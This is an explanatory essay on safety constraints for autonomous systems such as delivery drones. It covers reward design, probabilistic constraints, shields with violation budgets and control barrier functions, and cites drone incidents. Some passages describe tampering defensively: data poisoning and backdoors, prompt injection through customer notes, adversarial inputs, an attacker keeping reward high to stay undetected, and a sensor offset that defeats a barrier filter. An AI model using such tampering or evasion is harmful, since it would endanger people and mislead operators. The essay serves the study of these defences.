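# Keeping autonomous systems within safety constraints and resistant to tampering

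## Safety constraints, tampering and kinds of evidence

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions without a person approving each one. Driverless cars, warehouse robots, delivery drones and software agents that send emails or move money are examples. Many of them learn their behaviour from data or practice, whereas older machines followed rules written by an engineer, and this raises two problems. The first is how to keep the system within a safety constraint, a stated condition that it must not violate whatever its other goals. The second is tampering, in which someone may alter the data the system learns from, the finished model, or the inputs it receives in use, in order to change what it does.

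One example of an autonomous system is a delivery drone that carries small parcels from a depot to people's gardens. It has a camera, a learned program that picks its movements, and written instructions, which give the address, the operator's rules and perhaps a customer's request to leave the parcel behind the shed. It must not hit people or damage its surroundings. Real drones have caused such damage. On 4 February 2026, an Amazon Prime Air drone hit the side of an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, according to FOX Business' *Amazon Prime Air drone crashes into Texas apartment building*. In November 2026, another caught a fibre-optic cable while climbing away from a shampoo delivery near Detroit and came down on the garage next door, according to Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*.

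Such requirements are easier to state mathematically for a whole machine than for its parts. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, point out that "keep a minimum distance from any object" is simple to write down, while nobody has a good formal definition of what a module that recognises people in images should do. The distance rule covers the cable near Detroit, but the drone must still detect the cable to obey the rule.

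### What the reward leaves out

Systems like this often learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. The state is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next: the drone's position and speed, the wind, the battery, where the buildings and people are. An action is something the drone can do from there, such as changing its velocity. After each action the world moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the drone receives a reward, a number that the designers chose to mark progress. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and nowadays it is usually a neural network whose internal numbers (its weights) training adjusts. In the standard notation, which Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also use, training looks for the policy π with the largest value of

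V(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over all the ways the flight might go.

Training responds only to the total reward. Suppose the designers of a delivery drone give it 100 points for a delivery and take off one point per second. If a route two metres above a playground is four seconds quicker than a route along a canal, training favours the playground route, because the reward includes no penalty for flying close to people.

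Adding a penalty for accidents to the reward does not reliably make a system safe. In a small simulation in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, a drone had to deliver a parcel among buildings while wind pushed it off course 5% of the time. Although the reward included a penalty for crashing, the drone still learned the shortest and narrowest route, with a fairly high risk of hitting a building. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) report the same problem in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained a policy for a real miniature drone. Even with penalties for collisions and near approaches, a standard training algorithm gave up safety for a higher score, and larger penalties made the training unstable. On a squatting task for a humanoid robot, a well-chosen penalty worked about as well as their constrained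 method, but the right size depended heavily on the task and they saw no clear way to pick it in advance. Researchers therefore often keep the safety requirement out of the score and state it as a separate constraint, then make V(π) as large as possible subject to that constraint.

### Always, with a stated probability, on average

Wachi and colleagues compare seven ways of writing that constraint. Much of the difference is in how strictly it must hold. Let U be the number of moments in one flight when the drone is somewhere unsafe, such as within three metres of a person.

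- The constraint must always hold: P(U = 0) = 1.
- It must hold with a stated probability: P(U = 0) ≥ 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted risk per flight.
- It must hold on average: E[U] ≤ d, where d is the permitted average.

A limit on the average number of unsafe moments does not distinguish frequent brief violations from rare long ones. Suppose the limit is 0.1 unsafe moments per flight. A drone that is unsafe for one moment on every tenth flight meets it, and so does a drone that is unsafe for a hundred moments on one flight in a thousand. If the rule instead required 99% of flights to be entirely safe, the first drone would fail and the second would pass.

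The chance of at least one unsafe moment can never be larger than the average number of unsafe moments, so a strict enough limit on the average also limits the probability. A limit on the probability does not generally limit the average. Mestres and colleagues wanted a probability constraint, but training on it directly tended to stall, so they trained on an average cost that implies it, up to a small correction. Limiting the average is more cautious. A limit of 0.01 guarantees that at least 99% of flights are clean, but it also rejects the drone that strays once in a thousand flights, although 99.9% of its flights are clean. The two rules are equivalent for crashes, because a crash ends the flight and U can only be 0 or 1. They differ for violations that last or recur, such as hovering too near a window.

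The importance of a stated violation probability also depends on how often the system operates. Mint quotes Amazon's figure of nearly 6,000 drone flights a day. At one violation per 10,000 flights, a fleet that size would have about four violations a week.

Requiring a constraint to always hold can reduce performance. In the windy simulation, a shield (a component that checks each action and blocks unsafe ones) that allowed no risk sent the drone the long way round the building, and it earned less reward than drones whose shields tolerated a risk of 3% or 5%. The requirement can also be impossible to meet, because sometimes every route carries some risk, for instance when other aircraft behave erratically. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation would be catastrophic, but warns that they need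 accurate models and make systems behave conservatively. On that advice, a rule against hitting people should hold as close to always as the engineering allows, while a stated probability may be enough for a rule against clipping hedges. A condition that training merely encourages is weaker than any of these, and is the lowest of three safety levels in the review *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021).

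### Where someone can tamper

The earliest opportunity to tamper with the drone is in its training data. Its vision model learned from labelled pictures and its policy from recorded or simulated flights. Someone who can plant or alter part of that data can change what the drone later does, and may never come near it. This is called data poisoning. One version leaves a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is present.

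The stored model is a file, so a person with access to the depot's server could edit or replace it. Operators who build on a model from the internet have a further worry. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* that anyone who downloads a generative AI model with public weights can modify it with little oversight, that a modest amount of extra training can weaken or remove its safety behaviour, and that the provider's usage logs do not come with the file.

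Last, someone can tamper with the drone's inputs during use. They can alter what the camera sees so that the model gets it wrong (an adversarial example), feed false readings to a sensor, or put text in the customer's note that the drone's software follows as if the operator had written it (prompt injection).

A check for one kind of tampering can miss another, so it matters which kinds an operator has guarded against. Comparing the model file's digital fingerprint with the original catches a swapped file but not poisoned training data, because the poisoned model is the file the operator meant to install. A doctored scene in front of the camera changes neither the data nor the file, so checks on those would miss it.

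### Why a constraint depends on perception

Tampering with a system's inputs can also defeat its safety constraints. A shield calculates the distance to the nearest person based on the drone software's estimate of that person's position. If the vision model places the person ten metres to the left of where they stand, the shield can approve a fatal movement even though its calculations are correct.

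Much safety theory sets aside the problem of estimating the system's state. *Safe Learning in Robotics* assumes direct, if noisy, measurements of the robot's state. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, observe that existing shields, which they call safety filters, typically assume perfect information about the state. Their test case is a simulated aircraft that taxis along a runway, using a neural network to estimate its position from a small camera image. It must stay within ten metres of the centreline. Earlier analyses had guaranteed that this network and its steering rule would keep the aircraft on the runway from most starting positions, given clean images. Rober and colleagues then altered the images, with a tight limit on the change to each pixel value, and the aircraft ran off the runway. It stayed on when they added a shield that considers every position the true image could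 imply. That protection holds only for alterations up to the assumed size.

The harm from false inputs depends on the filter's design. *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (2026) reports tests in which random noise corrupted the distances that a simulated robot's filter received, while the simulated world stayed the same. Collisions rose sharply with one of the five filters even at low noise, while two others stayed fairly steady. A deliberate attacker could do more damage than random noise by choosing the most harmful errors.

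The same thing can happen without an attack. On 1 October 2025 an Amazon drone hit the boom of a mobile crane in Tolleson, Arizona. According to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes records of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), ground crews had scanned the area from rooftops at about 06:58 and found no obstruction. Workers raised the crane between 07:30 and 08:00, and the drone struck it at 09:49. The crews' next scan was due around midday, so the operator's latest information still showed the route as clear.

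### Resisting, detecting, reporting and failing safely

People tend to use "secure" or "robust" for four separate abilities. A drone resists tampering if its behaviour stays acceptable after somebody has altered something. Detection means that the drone or its operator notices the alteration, and reporting means that someone who can act on it finds out. A drone fails safely if it ends up somewhere harmless, such as on empty ground with its propellers stopped, when its perception or policy can no longer be trusted.

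A system can have one of these properties without the others. Rober and colleagues' aircraft shield resists attacks by accounting for the worst permitted alteration at every step, without detecting whether an attack is under way. The safeguards in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) include slowing the vehicle when its perception becomes unstable, which helps it fail more safely and also requires no attack detection.

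A skilled attacker is hard to detect because they can leave the visible results unchanged. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) sets out to model an attacker that causes as many violations as possible while keeping the reward high, since a sudden drop would reveal the attack. An operator who watched only delivery times would notice nothing odd. A shield can reach a state in which it permits no action, and Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, suggest treating this as an early warning and a reason to return to manual control. The operator cannot tell from this warning alone whether the cause is an attacker, fog or a poor design.

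Seshia and colleagues propose that a system monitor the assumptions behind its guarantee while it runs and give the human operator an understandable explanation when it may not be able to meet its specification. The Tolleson collisions show why speed matters. A second drone flew into the same crane while the crane operator was still looking into the first collision.

Failing safely can also depend on perception. When Amazon's current drone meets trouble, it uses its onboard perception system to find a clear spot on the ground and makes what the company calls a "safe contingent landing." One did so in Waco, Texas, in November 2025 after clipping an internet cable, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) reports that in December 2024, faulty readings from lidar (laser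 distance sensors) led the software on two test drones to register a landing while they were still in the air, one of them at 217 feet. The drones then stopped their propellers, which would have been correct on the ground.

### What each kind of evidence can show

According to Seshia and colleagues, a mathematical proof of safety needs a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. A successful proof covers every case the models contain, including cases nobody would have thought to test, which no other kind of evidence does. It covers nothing outside the models, so a proof that the drone avoids every obstacle on its map would not have helped with the crane.

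Proofs also depend on conditions that may not hold in practice. Mestres and colleagues prove a bound on how far their training method can stray from its constraint, provided that each update uses enough trial runs and small enough steps. They acknowledge that their experiments did not meet those conditions. Their drone still avoided its obstacles, and the safety they observed was better than the bound, but the evidence for that drone's safety comes from the experiment.

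A controlled experiment changes one thing and holds the rest constant, so it can show what causes what. In the lidar study, the researchers ran identical driving scenarios with normal perception, with injected errors, and with errors plus safeguards, so differences in behaviour had to come from the errors or the safeguards. Such experiments cover only the scenes and attacks the researchers choose, often in simulation, so a defence that survives every attack they try may still fail against another.

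A field record covers real operations and real failures. Mint cites Amazon's statement that its drones have delivered hundreds of thousands of packages in 2026 and that incidents are "extremely rare", but the statement includes no incident rate. As a statistical rule of thumb, after n independent flights without a given kind of accident, one can be about 95% confident that its rate is below 3/n. So 300,000 flights without such an accident would support a rate below one in 100,000, if the flights were alike and the software had not changed. They would provide very little evidence about tampering, because perhaps nobody tried it and attackers do not strike at random.

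An incident report reconstructs one failure and can reveal a cause that nobody had put into a model or a test. It cannot show how often the failure happens, and the set of reports is incomplete. For example, the NTSB declined to investigate the Waco cable strike because the incident did not meet its threshold, although the Federal Aviation Administration opened an inquiry. Secondhand accounts can also get details wrong. As FLYING notes, Bloomberg reported that rain had interfered with the sensors in the December 2024 crashes, but the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. OECD's *Amazon Drone Incident* (2025), an entry in a public incident database with an AI-generated summary, still includes the rain, so anyone using it to tally the causes of drone accidents could repeat the error.

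## Proofs that unsafe actions are blocked

A shield lets engineers prove safety properties of a learned system without analysing its neural network, because the system can carry out only the actions that the shield allows. Engineers compute the shield in advance from a specification, which states what must never happen, and an environment model, which describes what each action can lead to. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea from ordinary control software to reinforcement learning. Its goals were for the specification to hold during training as well as afterwards, and for the shield to step in only when an action could lead to a violation.

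### Stating the rule

The specification uses temporal logic, a notation for describing how events unfold over time. The symbol G means "at every moment" and X means "at the next moment". "G ¬collision" requires that a collision never happens, and "G(touchdown → X motors-off)" requires the motors to be off at the moment after any touchdown. Software translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that processes the flight moment by moment and stores whatever part of the past the rule depends on. Combining the automaton with the environment model turns the rule into a set of unsafe states that the system must never enter.

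This works for rules whose violation can be detected within a finite time, such as "never hit a building" or "reach the target within 30 minutes". It doesn't work for "deliver the parcel eventually", because no finite flight log can prove that the drone will never deliver it. A drone that stays in the depot satisfies every rule against collisions, so the proofs below don't show that the parcel will arrive.

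An absolute guarantee requires an environment model that lists every possible outcome of each action. The model can be coarse and needs no probabilities. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litres flow out each second whether it is open or closed. Each valve setting must last at least three seconds. The shield they compute prevents the valve from being opened when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second could fill it. The algorithm derives this limit from the flow rates and the three-second minimum, without it being written into the specification.

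### The world as an opponent

To get an absolute guarantee, the calculation treats the world as an opponent in a game. The drone picks an action, and then the opponent picks the worst outcome that the model allows. The standard method for solving this safety game works backwards from the unsafe states:

1. Mark every unsafe state.
2. Go through the unmarked states. If every action available in a state has at least one possible outcome that is already marked, mark that state too, because the opponent can pick that outcome whatever the drone does.
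3. Repeat step 2 until a full pass marks nothing new.
4. In each unmarked state, allow only the actions whose possible outcomes are all unmarked.

Suppose a drone flies up the map below, one row per turn. Each turn it steers one column left, goes straight, or steers one column right, and then a gust may push it one column to the right. Steering left therefore leaves it one column to the left or in the same column, and steering right moves it one or two columns to the right. A building fills columns 3 to 5 of row 4, with open air everywhere else, including beyond the edges of the map.

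| | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 | Col. 6 | Col. 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 4 | | | building | building | building | | |
| Row 3 | | | pass 1 | pass 1 | | | |
| Row 2 | | | pass 2 | | | | |
| Row 1 | | | | | | | |

The first pass marks columns 3 and 4 of row 3. From column 3, steering left fails if a gust comes, and the other two actions hit the building with or without one. From column 4, steering right fails if no gust comes. Column 5 stays unmarked because steering right always clears the building. The second pass marks column 3 of row 2, where every action could lead to one of the two cells just marked. The third pass checks column 3 of row 1, where steering right leads to column 4 or 5 of row 2. Both are unmarked, so the third pass marks nothing and the calculation stops.

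In column 3 of row 1, the shield allows the drone only to steer right, although the building's left edge is nearer. A gust could cancel a left turn and leave the drone in the marked cell of row 2, from which no action guarantees escape.

Every unmarked state has at least one action whose outcomes are all unmarked, since otherwise step 2 would have marked it. A drone that starts in an unmarked state and obeys the shield therefore always has an allowed action and never enters a marked state. The shield also blocks no more than it must. Any action it blocks could lead to a marked state, from which the opponent can force a violation, so no shield with the same guarantee on the same model could allow that action.

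### Before or after the choice

Engineers can place a shield before or after the policy's choice of action. A shield before the choice gives the policy a list of safe actions. This is easy when the learning algorithm already accepts a list of forbidden actions, as several common ones do. A shield after the choice checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. Engineers can add this second kind to a finished policy that they cannot retrain.

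Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways for a policy to learn when the shield replaces its action during training. They either punish the rejected action or credit it with the reward that the replacement earned. Neither option ensures that the final policy avoids unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training. They also let the policy submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one.

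In one simulation of a car learning to drive round a block, the shield took two seconds to compute. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar result for a delivery drone that shares a grid with a second drone, which is assumed to be trying to hit it. Both learners ended up with similar rewards, but the shielded one got there in a fraction of the time and never violated the constraint. These experiments show that an absolute guarantee need not slow learning down. Both were simulated, so they do not test whether a model of a real street would be accurate.

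### Allowing a little risk

An absolute shield treats a gust that comes once in a million flights the same way as one that comes every minute. A probabilistic shield takes likelihood into account. Its model gives each outcome a probability, and the calculation finds x(s), the smallest achievable chance of a crash from state s:

x(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a leads from state s to state s′. The value of x is 1 in unsafe states and 0 once the drone has passed the building.

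Suppose gusts come 5% of the time. In column 3 of row 3, steering left crashes the drone with probability 0.05. In column 3 of row 2, the drone can steer left on both turns and crash only if a gust comes both times, so the risk is 0.05² = 0.0025. Going straight from there has a risk of at least 0.095. A shield with a limit of 3% would allow steering left in row 2 and block the other two actions. It would also let a drone in column 3 of row 1 pass the building on the left, which the absolute shield forbids. These calculations usually cover a fixed number of steps, such as the length of a mission, because even a tiny risk adds up to near certainty if the drone faces it often enough.

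A probabilistic shield usually allows an action if a drone could still keep its risk within the limit afterwards by flying as safely as possible. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* defines the shields this way and points out a flaw. Suppose the risk of a crash over four steps must not exceed 0.1, and at each step the drone can take either a harmless action or a shortcut with a crash risk of 0.1. The shield allows the shortcut at the first step because the drone could avoid any further risk. If the drone survives, the shield allows the shortcut again at the next step, because it ignores the risk already taken. A drone that takes the shortcut at all four steps crashes with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34, even though the shield allowed each one.

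The same thing happens in experiments. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) tested shields on simulated drone deliveries, with obstacles and a zone where the drone could hit other drones. A shield that judged each step separately, with a limit of 20%, allowed every action of a policy that ignored safety and crashed on 24% of flights. On the same map, a drone that moved at random under such a shield crashed 5.2% of the time, although the limit was 1%.

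### Keeping a budget

The remedy is to treat the limit as a violation budget that the drone uses up as it takes risks. Let y be the budget before a shortcut with crash risk 0.1, and y′ the budget if the drone survives. A crash costs a full budget of 1, and the average over both outcomes must not exceed y:

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × y′ ≤ y

If y is 0.1, then y′ must be 0. A second shortcut would need a budget of at least 0.1, so the shield blocks it. With a starting budget of 0.2, surviving one shortcut leaves 0.111 and surviving two leaves 0.012, so the shield blocks a third. The total risk of the two shortcuts is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, which is within the limit of 0.2.

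The budget is harder to manage when chance sends the drone down different routes. An absolute shield makes every policy obey its rule and never interferes with a policy that already obeys it. Heck and colleagues use the difficulty with routes to prove that ordinary probabilistic shields cannot always do both. In some models, they must either let a policy exceed the limit or interfere with one that meets it. In a drone version of their example, the wind sends the drone into Elm Street or Oak Street with equal probability. Each street has a clear path and a path that always ends in a crash, and the limit is an unrealistically high crash probability of 0.5. A policy that takes the bad path in only one of the streets meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always crashes. The shield has information only about the street the drone is in, not about what the policy would have done in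 the other one. To avoid interfering with either of the policies that meet the limit, it must allow the bad path in each street, which also lets through the policy that always crashes.

Heck and colleagues get round this by using previously observed choices to determine which risks the shield allows. They start with a shield that allows no avoidable risk and add one observed choice at a time, keeping each addition only if the most dangerous policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. On the drone map with the 20% limit, a shield built this way from logged flights allowed 66% of the reckless policy's actions and brought its crash rate down to 20%. A version extended between flights allowed 54% of actions and gave a crash rate of 16%, while the absolute shield allowed 21% of actions.

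The shield must not update itself during flight. If it did, it would give the whole budget to whichever street the drone was on, Elm Street or Oak Street, and the drone would always crash. Heck and colleagues prove that such updates can let unsafe policies through. Their shields also need the exact probability of every outcome, which operators of real drones do not have.

### Learning the probabilities from samples

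One way to estimate the probabilities is to count outcomes. If a gust occurred in 3 of 100 trials of an action, the estimate is 3%. Such point estimates are unreliable when data are scarce. After ten trials without a gust, the estimate is 0%, although the true probability could be 25%.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses a range for each probability. The standard Clopper–Pearson formula gives a 95% interval of 0 to 31% after ten trials without a gust, and 0 to 3.6% after a hundred. A real model needs wider intervals, because they must all contain the true probabilities at once. The opponent from the safety game is weaker here, because it only chooses the probability of a gust from within the interval, and the gusts still occur by chance.

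The shield uses the same budget rule with this worst case built in. Suppose the drone is in state s with budget y, and its policy proposes action a. The policy must also say how much budget v(s′) it would have in each possible next state s′. The shield accepts the proposal if

max over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) · v(s′) ≤ y, with β(s′) ≤ v(s′) ≤ 1

Here 𝒫(s, a) is the set of probabilities consistent with the samples, and β(s′) is an upper bound on the crash risk from s′ if the drone flies as safely as it can while the opponent picks the worst probabilities. β is 1 for a crash, so every crash uses up a full budget. If the policy picks at random among several actions, the condition applies to the average over them. If a shortcut's crash risk lies between 0.05 and 0.15, a budget of 0.1 is too small because the worst case is 0.15. A budget of 0.2 is enough and leaves at most 0.059 after a safe passage.

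The impossibility proof of Heck and colleagues does not apply here because the policy outputs how it will divide its budget. The shields in that proof observe only the actions a policy chooses, which do not reveal the plan it is following. Here, a policy that would take the bad path in Elm Street assigns a budget of 1 to Elm Street and 0 to Oak Street before the wind determines the street. The average is 0.5, so the shield accepts the assignment and then enforces the safe path in Oak Street.

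Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that this shield is sound and optimal. Soundness means that every policy the shield accepts meets the limit for all probabilities in the intervals. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, the real system also meets the limit, so the guarantee holds with the same confidence as the intervals. Optimality means that, when β is exact, the shield loses no reward compared with any policy that meets the limit throughout the intervals. When β is approximate, they bound the loss.

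An optimal shield can still rule out policies that would be safe in reality. It rules out many when there are few samples, because the intervals are wide, and fewer as more samples are collected.

The tests covered two versions each of three simulated tasks, including a grid world and a Pacman game, with between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state. Shields built on point estimates often scored well but frequently missed the required safety level with small and moderate samples. The robust shields met it throughout. They earned less reward when samples were few and came close to a shield with perfect knowledge when samples were plentiful. With the smallest samples, they sometimes could not be built because no policy met the limit in the worst case.

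Each safety measurement came from only 15 test episodes, averaged over three repetitions. That is enough to expose a shield that fails often, but not to distinguish a 1% risk from a 3% risk. The main evidence that the robust shields respect a tight limit is therefore the proof.

### What the engineers must know beforehand

The robust shields that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues published in 2026 need different knowledge in advance. Engineers need a simulator in which they can try every action in every state. They also need to know either which outcomes are possible or the smallest probability that any possible outcome can have. Without either of these facts, no amount of data proves that an outcome never happens, because it might just be rare.

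Some operators have only old flight records. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) builds a shield from a fixed set of records and uses it to restrict a new policy trained on the same records. The method requires knowing which outcomes are possible and which states are unsafe, and it also uses intervals and worst cases. In four simulated tasks, with 1,000 runs of each experiment, shielding helped most when records were scarce. In the Pacman task, the worst 1% of shielded runs had a better average than the unshielded runs as a whole, at every data set size. In a frozen-lake crossing game, policies trained on little data stayed out of the holes but did not reach the goal.

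Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start without any records and estimate the probabilities while the system learns, recomputing the shield every 1,000 training episodes. In a task where the system had to visit checkpoints near a gravity well, the final unshielded policy was unsafe in 99% of episodes, compared with about 4% for the policy trained with their standard shield. Training still carries some risk because the system takes a random action on 5% of steps, ignoring the shield, to keep learning about actions the shield would block.

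Both methods check each step without counting past risk, so they still have the flaw that turns a 0.1 limit into a 0.34 risk. They guarantee that each approved action leaves a safe enough way forward, which is weaker than a limit on the risk of the whole flight. Safety also depends on how far ahead they look. Brorholt and colleagues built a task in which the system chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, each 100 steps long. The final policy was unsafe 40% of the time with a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, and never unsafe with 100 steps or more.

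One version of the method in *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) does not use a full model. It trains one policy to do the task and a backup policy to avoid violations. The shield estimates the risk of taking the proposed action and then switching to the backup policy. If that risk exceeds the allowance for the current step, the backup policy acts instead. The allowances add up to the overall limit ε, so each step of a 100-step flight with a 1% limit could have an allowance of 0.01%.

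The method has an exact mode that needs all the probabilities, a model-based mode that estimates them from experience, and a model-free mode that estimates the risk directly. The two learning modes need to know only how many steps ahead a danger can appear, but their guarantees hold only after enough experience. Goodall and Belardinelli compared the exact mode with an earlier shield that splits its budget among the possible next states, and the exact mode earned more reward in all four simulated tasks. They attribute this to the learner having a more complicated choice to make when the budget must be split.

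Their safety theorem needs a small correction. It requires the backup policy alone to have a risk below ε from the start, but leaves that risk out when it adds up the allowances for each step. Suppose the limit is 10% over two steps, with an allowance of 5% for each. If the first step has an unavoidable risk of 9%, the backup policy takes that step. The shield can then allow an action with a risk of 4.9% on the second step, which brings the total to about 13.5%. The bound holds if the backup policy's starting risk counts towards the limit. This correction makes little difference for a drone that starts from a safe place.

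| Construction | What engineers must know beforehand | Does it limit risk over a whole flight? |
|---|---|---|
| Alshiekh and colleagues | Every outcome that each action can have | Yes, to zero |
| Heck and colleagues | The exact probability of every outcome | Yes |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | The unsafe states, and either the possible outcomes or the smallest probability of any outcome; also a simulator to sample | Yes, with the confidence of the intervals |
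| Goodall and Belardinelli | All probabilities in the exact mode; otherwise how many steps ahead danger can show | Yes, if the starting risk counts; in the learning modes, only after enough experience |
| Galesloot and colleagues | The unsafe states and the possible outcomes; also a set of records | No |
| Brorholt and colleagues | The unsafe states and the possible outcomes | No |

### Wrong models, large models and missing actions

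The most serious objection to all these proofs is that the model may be wrong. Alshiekh and colleagues guarantee the shield only in worlds that fit the model, so their calculation counts the game as won if something happens that the model rules out. After that, the guarantee no longer holds. Such an event proves the model wrong, so a drone that logged it could warn its operator. In a case like the crane in Tolleson, though, the first sign of the error might be the collision.

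Learning the probabilities from samples does not remove this problem. The intervals account for chance variation in the samples, but they are valid only if the samples come from the conditions in which the drone will fly. If a simulator's gusts are weaker than those between real buildings, drawing more samples from it only narrows the interval around the wrong number. Someone could cause the same error deliberately by tampering with flight records, and the proof would still succeed.

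Model size is another difficulty, because the calculation for an absolute guarantee takes time proportional to the size of the model, which grows quickly as details are added. A map of 100 by 100 cells with 20 heights has 200,000 positions. Five possible speeds in each of three directions bring that to 25 million states, and adding the position of one other aircraft brings it to 5 trillion. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that the best current methods can handle billions. Engineers can shrink the model by leaving out whatever does not affect safety, such as the delivery address or the temperature. If that is not enough, they must use a coarser model, which makes the shield more cautious, or methods for continuous motion such as barrier functions.

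Using a finished shield takes much less computation than constructing one. The slowest shield that Heck and colleagues tested on a drone map with 1,859 states handled about 700 queries per second.

Finally, the shield may have no safe action to allow. This cannot happen with an absolute shield if the drone starts in an unmarked state and the model is right. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove the same for their shield when the starting risk is within the budget. It can happen with a shield that checks each step separately, because a risk it allowed may lead to a state where every action exceeds the limit. Engineers then need a fallback, such as landing or taking the least dangerous action available. The shields of Galesloot and colleagues and of Brorholt and colleagues allow any action whose risk is close to that of the safest one.

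A shield that often relies on its fallback gives little assurance. In tests by Brorholt and colleagues, the standard shield used its fallback for most of the first 1,000 episodes, because it had no data and every action looked unsafe. In an aircraft-avoidance task it did so for much longer, and the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, although the limit for each decision was 5%.

With a budget-based shield, engineers can calculate an upper bound on the risk from the starting state before take-off. If the bound is above the limit, they can collect more samples, refine the model, accept a higher limit or keep the drone on the ground.

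## Proofs for machines in continuous motion

A control barrier function is a formula, h, that turns the machine's state into a single number, which is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The safety constraint then becomes a limit on how fast h may fall, which an on-board computer can check hundreds of times a second. This method doesn't need the list of states that makes shields impractical for large models.

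### Slowing down near the edge

In the 1940s, the mathematician Nagumo proved that a moving system stays inside a region exactly when h is never falling at the region's edge, where h = 0. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe how later researchers extended this condition to the inside of the region. Early versions required that h never fall anywhere. Under that rule, a drone could never move closer to a building, even from a kilometre away. The modern condition is looser:

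ḣ ≥ −γh

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and γ is a positive constant that the engineers choose. When h is large, it may fall quickly, but the permitted rate of fall shrinks along with h and reaches zero at h = 0.

Under the condition, h multiplied by e^(γt) never decreases, because its rate of change, (ḣ + γh)e^(γt), is never negative. So h at time t is at least h(0)e^(−γt), and if h starts positive, it stays positive.

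Suppose a vehicle must stop 1 m short of an obstacle, and let h be its distance to the stopping line. When the obstacle is 3 m away, h = 2 m. If the vehicle drives straight at the obstacle, h falls at the vehicle's speed, and the condition becomes a speed limit of γh. With γ = 1 per second, the limit is 2 m/s at h = 2 m and 0.5 m/s at h = 0.5 m. A vehicle that starts at h = 2 m and always drives at the limit has 0.74 m left after one second, 0.27 m after two and 0.10 m after three, and it never crosses the line. Doubling γ doubles the speed limit at every distance, so the vehicle approaches faster and brakes later.

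The condition also brings a machine back if something pushes it out of the safe region. At h = −0.5 m, h must rise at 0.5 m/s or faster. Ames, Coogan and colleagues also report that the approach is not needlessly strict. If any smooth controller can keep the machine inside a bounded region, then, under mild technical conditions, h satisfies a condition of this kind, with some increasing function of h in place of γh.

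### Changing the action as little as possible

The learned policy proposes an action, and a safety filter then finds the closest action that meets the condition:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² over actions u, subject to ḣ ≥ −γh

At h = 2 m, the filter leaves a proposed speed of 1.5 m/s alone and cuts 3 m/s to 2 m/s. If a drone flies diagonally, at 3 m/s towards a wall and 4 m/s along it, the filter cuts only the speed towards the wall, to 2 m/s. It does this by solving a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that computers solve very quickly. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) cites controllers of this type that ran 200 to 1,000 times a second on a human-sized walking robot and on scale cars. In the paper's simulated cruise control, the distance to the car in front is a hard constraint, and the controller departs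 from the driver's chosen speed when keeping that speed would violate the constraint.

Like the proof for a shield, this proof assumes nothing about the policy, so the filter still limits the speed towards the wall even if someone has poisoned the policy's training data.

### Four assumptions

The guarantee depends on a correct estimate of the machine's state, an accurate model of how the machine moves, disturbances within a known limit, and strong enough actuators (motors, brakes or control surfaces).

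The state estimate is the easiest of these to attack. Suppose a tampered sensor adds 1 m to every distance. When the vehicle is 2 m from the obstacle, the sensor reads 3 m, so the filter calculates h = 2 m and allows 2 m/s, although the true h is 1 m. The calculated h obeys the condition at every moment and never falls below zero, as the proof requires. But a vehicle driving as fast as the filter allows crosses the stopping line after 0.7 seconds at 1 m/s, and is within a centimetre of the obstacle after just over five seconds. With an error of 2 m, it would hit the obstacle at 1 m/s.

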